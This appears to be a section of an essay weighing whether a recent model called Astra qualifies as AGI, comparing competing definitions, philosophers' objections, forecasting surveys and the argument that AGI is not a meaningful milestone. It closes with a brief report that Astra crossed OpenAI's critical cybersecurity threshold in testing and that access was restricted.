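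Chen and colleagues look for ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning (breadth), and strong performance in each (depth). Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues credit the leading models with the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because very few humans would reach it.

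They also drop several other requirements. They argue that a general intelligence can make mistakes, since people have false memories. It does not need a body, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. Nor does it need goals of its own, since an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. If the models of early 2026 met these criteria, Astra presumably does too.

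Daniel Story, one of the philosophers responding to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but call it "an anthropocentric bias" to include tasks that need a body. A waiter crossing a crowded room with a full tray has to predict where everyone will step, and it is hard to see why that prediction shouldn't count as cognitive, even if moving a limb doesn't.

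Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A big enough table of stored answers could produce a sensible reply to any typed question, he says, and nobody would call it intelligent. When we judge another person intelligent, we also know they have a brain like ours. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but would have to look harder if the shop also sold convincing imitations.

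Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but it is stronger evidence about real systems than his lookup-table example suggests. A table covering every possible conversation would not fit in the visible universe, so a model that answers truly new questions must be doing something other than looking up the answers.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, argues that people and language models aren't comparable because engineers know how the models work. He says statistical prediction of text is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. As evidence of AGI, he would want behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain. But every artificial system has a mechanism, and a good enough account of it would always disqualify the system. By the same reasoning, people would no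 longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

In a longer reply, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus question the definition. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible ability in many environments, and that recent authors have weakened it to mean good scores on benchmarks or the ability to do paid work. But the link between AGI and work is older than this suggests. Gubrud's 1997 account of AGI already mentioned running factories, and Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, two years before Legg and Hutter published the formal definition that the reply treats as a standard.

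Their point about robustness doesn't depend on that history. They cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently. Two raters can therefore agree on most test items yet behave very differently where a wrong answer does harm. Testers could detect this difference by including more such cases, so it is a stronger objection to narrow behavioural tests than to behavioural tests in general.

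The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) mainly faults the question that Chen and colleagues ask, and objects that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several families of definitions.

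| Family of definitions | Result for the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Passed |
| Levels of capability | Did not pass |
| Human mental abilities | Did not pass |
| Skill acquisition | Did not pass |
| Economic work | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing labour |
| Rejection of AGI as a yes-or-no matter | No verdict |

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did all the scoring alone, and calls in the preprint for others to repeat the exercise. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before any model did well on ARC-AGI-3. Repeating the exercise with Astra might give a different result for skill acquisition, though probably not for human mental abilities.

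### Forecasts of different things

If definitions differ on whether a current system is AGI, forecasts based on them should also differ on when AGI will arrive. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has two long-running questions about AGI, each requiring a single system to do four things.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the Loebner Prize type | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
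| Knowledge and language | Get 90% on sentences where common sense settles what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college-entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Other | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car with a robot |
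| Forecast in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The four-year gap is probably due mostly to the model car and the harder Turing test, since models have long done well on exams like those in the second column. Readers who see only "AGI by 2028" or "AGI by 2032" in a headline can't tell that the later forecast requires a robot, while the earlier one requires playing an old video game.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding definition, in which an AGI is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. An expert who held both median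 views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at $0.8\times0.5=40\%$.

Different people answered the Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute questions, so the difference in definitions can't explain the whole gap between 2032 and 2050. But the institute's two groups used the same definition and differed by only three years, which suggests that the definition matters a good deal.

A survey by AI Impacts, a research group, better separates the effect of the wording from differences between the people answering. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, randomly assigning them to different questions. Some forecast when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when this would be true of every *occupation*. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. *Definitional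 alignment before capability alignment* also cites these dates.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Asking about occupations instead of tasks should therefore not have made the forecast later, but it moved the date back by 69 years. Perhaps "occupation" made researchers picture a surgeon or a teacher, whose work involves judgment and responsibility, while "task" made them picture something short and well defined.

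### Is AGI incoherent, vague or not worth measuring?

One explanation for this disagreement is that the concept of AGI is at least partly incoherent. Aguilera Briones observes that the leading definitions measure different quantities, rather than giving rival estimates of the same one. Astra's results fit that view, since it is close to perfect on one set of games but completes fewer than half of another test's workflows. The concept isn't wholly incoherent, though, because it has some clear cases. A pocket calculator isn't an AGI under any of these definitions, and a machine that could learn and do everything that any person can would satisfy nearly all of those based on people.

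Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, has defended the term "AGI" by comparing it to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region has no exact edge, but a driver leaving New York still knows which way to go, and the uncertainty matters only near the end of the trip. Most useful words have similarly inexact boundaries. For example, people can tell a bald man from a hairy one without agreeing on how many hairs make the difference. Chen and colleagues likewise say that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases.

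Irving's comparison explains why researchers could discuss AGI sensibly when every system was far from it. It is less useful now because, if Astra is near the edge, the term is vague in exactly the cases people want to settle. People may also mean different things by the term. A driver told to go to "Portland" needs to know whether that means Oregon or Maine, and a precise map of either city's boundary won't help. Someone who defines AGI as efficient learning may believe that Astra is nearly there, while someone who defines it as the ability to hold most jobs believes that Astra is still far away, and both could be right.

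Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think reaching AGI would matter little in itself. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden economic effects, because firms and institutions take years to adopt a technology and reorganise around it. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first test was unmistakable and whose military value was immediate.

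The financial markets' reaction to Astra fits this view. Halperin told Roytburg that he would expect AGI to raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of expected economic growth. Astra's release hardly moved real rates. He also cited research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Investors can be wrong, though, and Halperin interprets the same evidence differently. He thinks AGI would be an economic milestone and that it hasn't arrived.

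Huang has also called AGI a senseless milestone, on an earnings call shortly before he declared that it had arrived, according to TechSpot.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for economic effects, which depend on wide adoption, but some dangers need only a few users. Business Standard reports that Astra is the first model to cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself. During testing, it found and used two such weaknesses in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. OpenAI restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users without having to decide whether Astra was an AGI.
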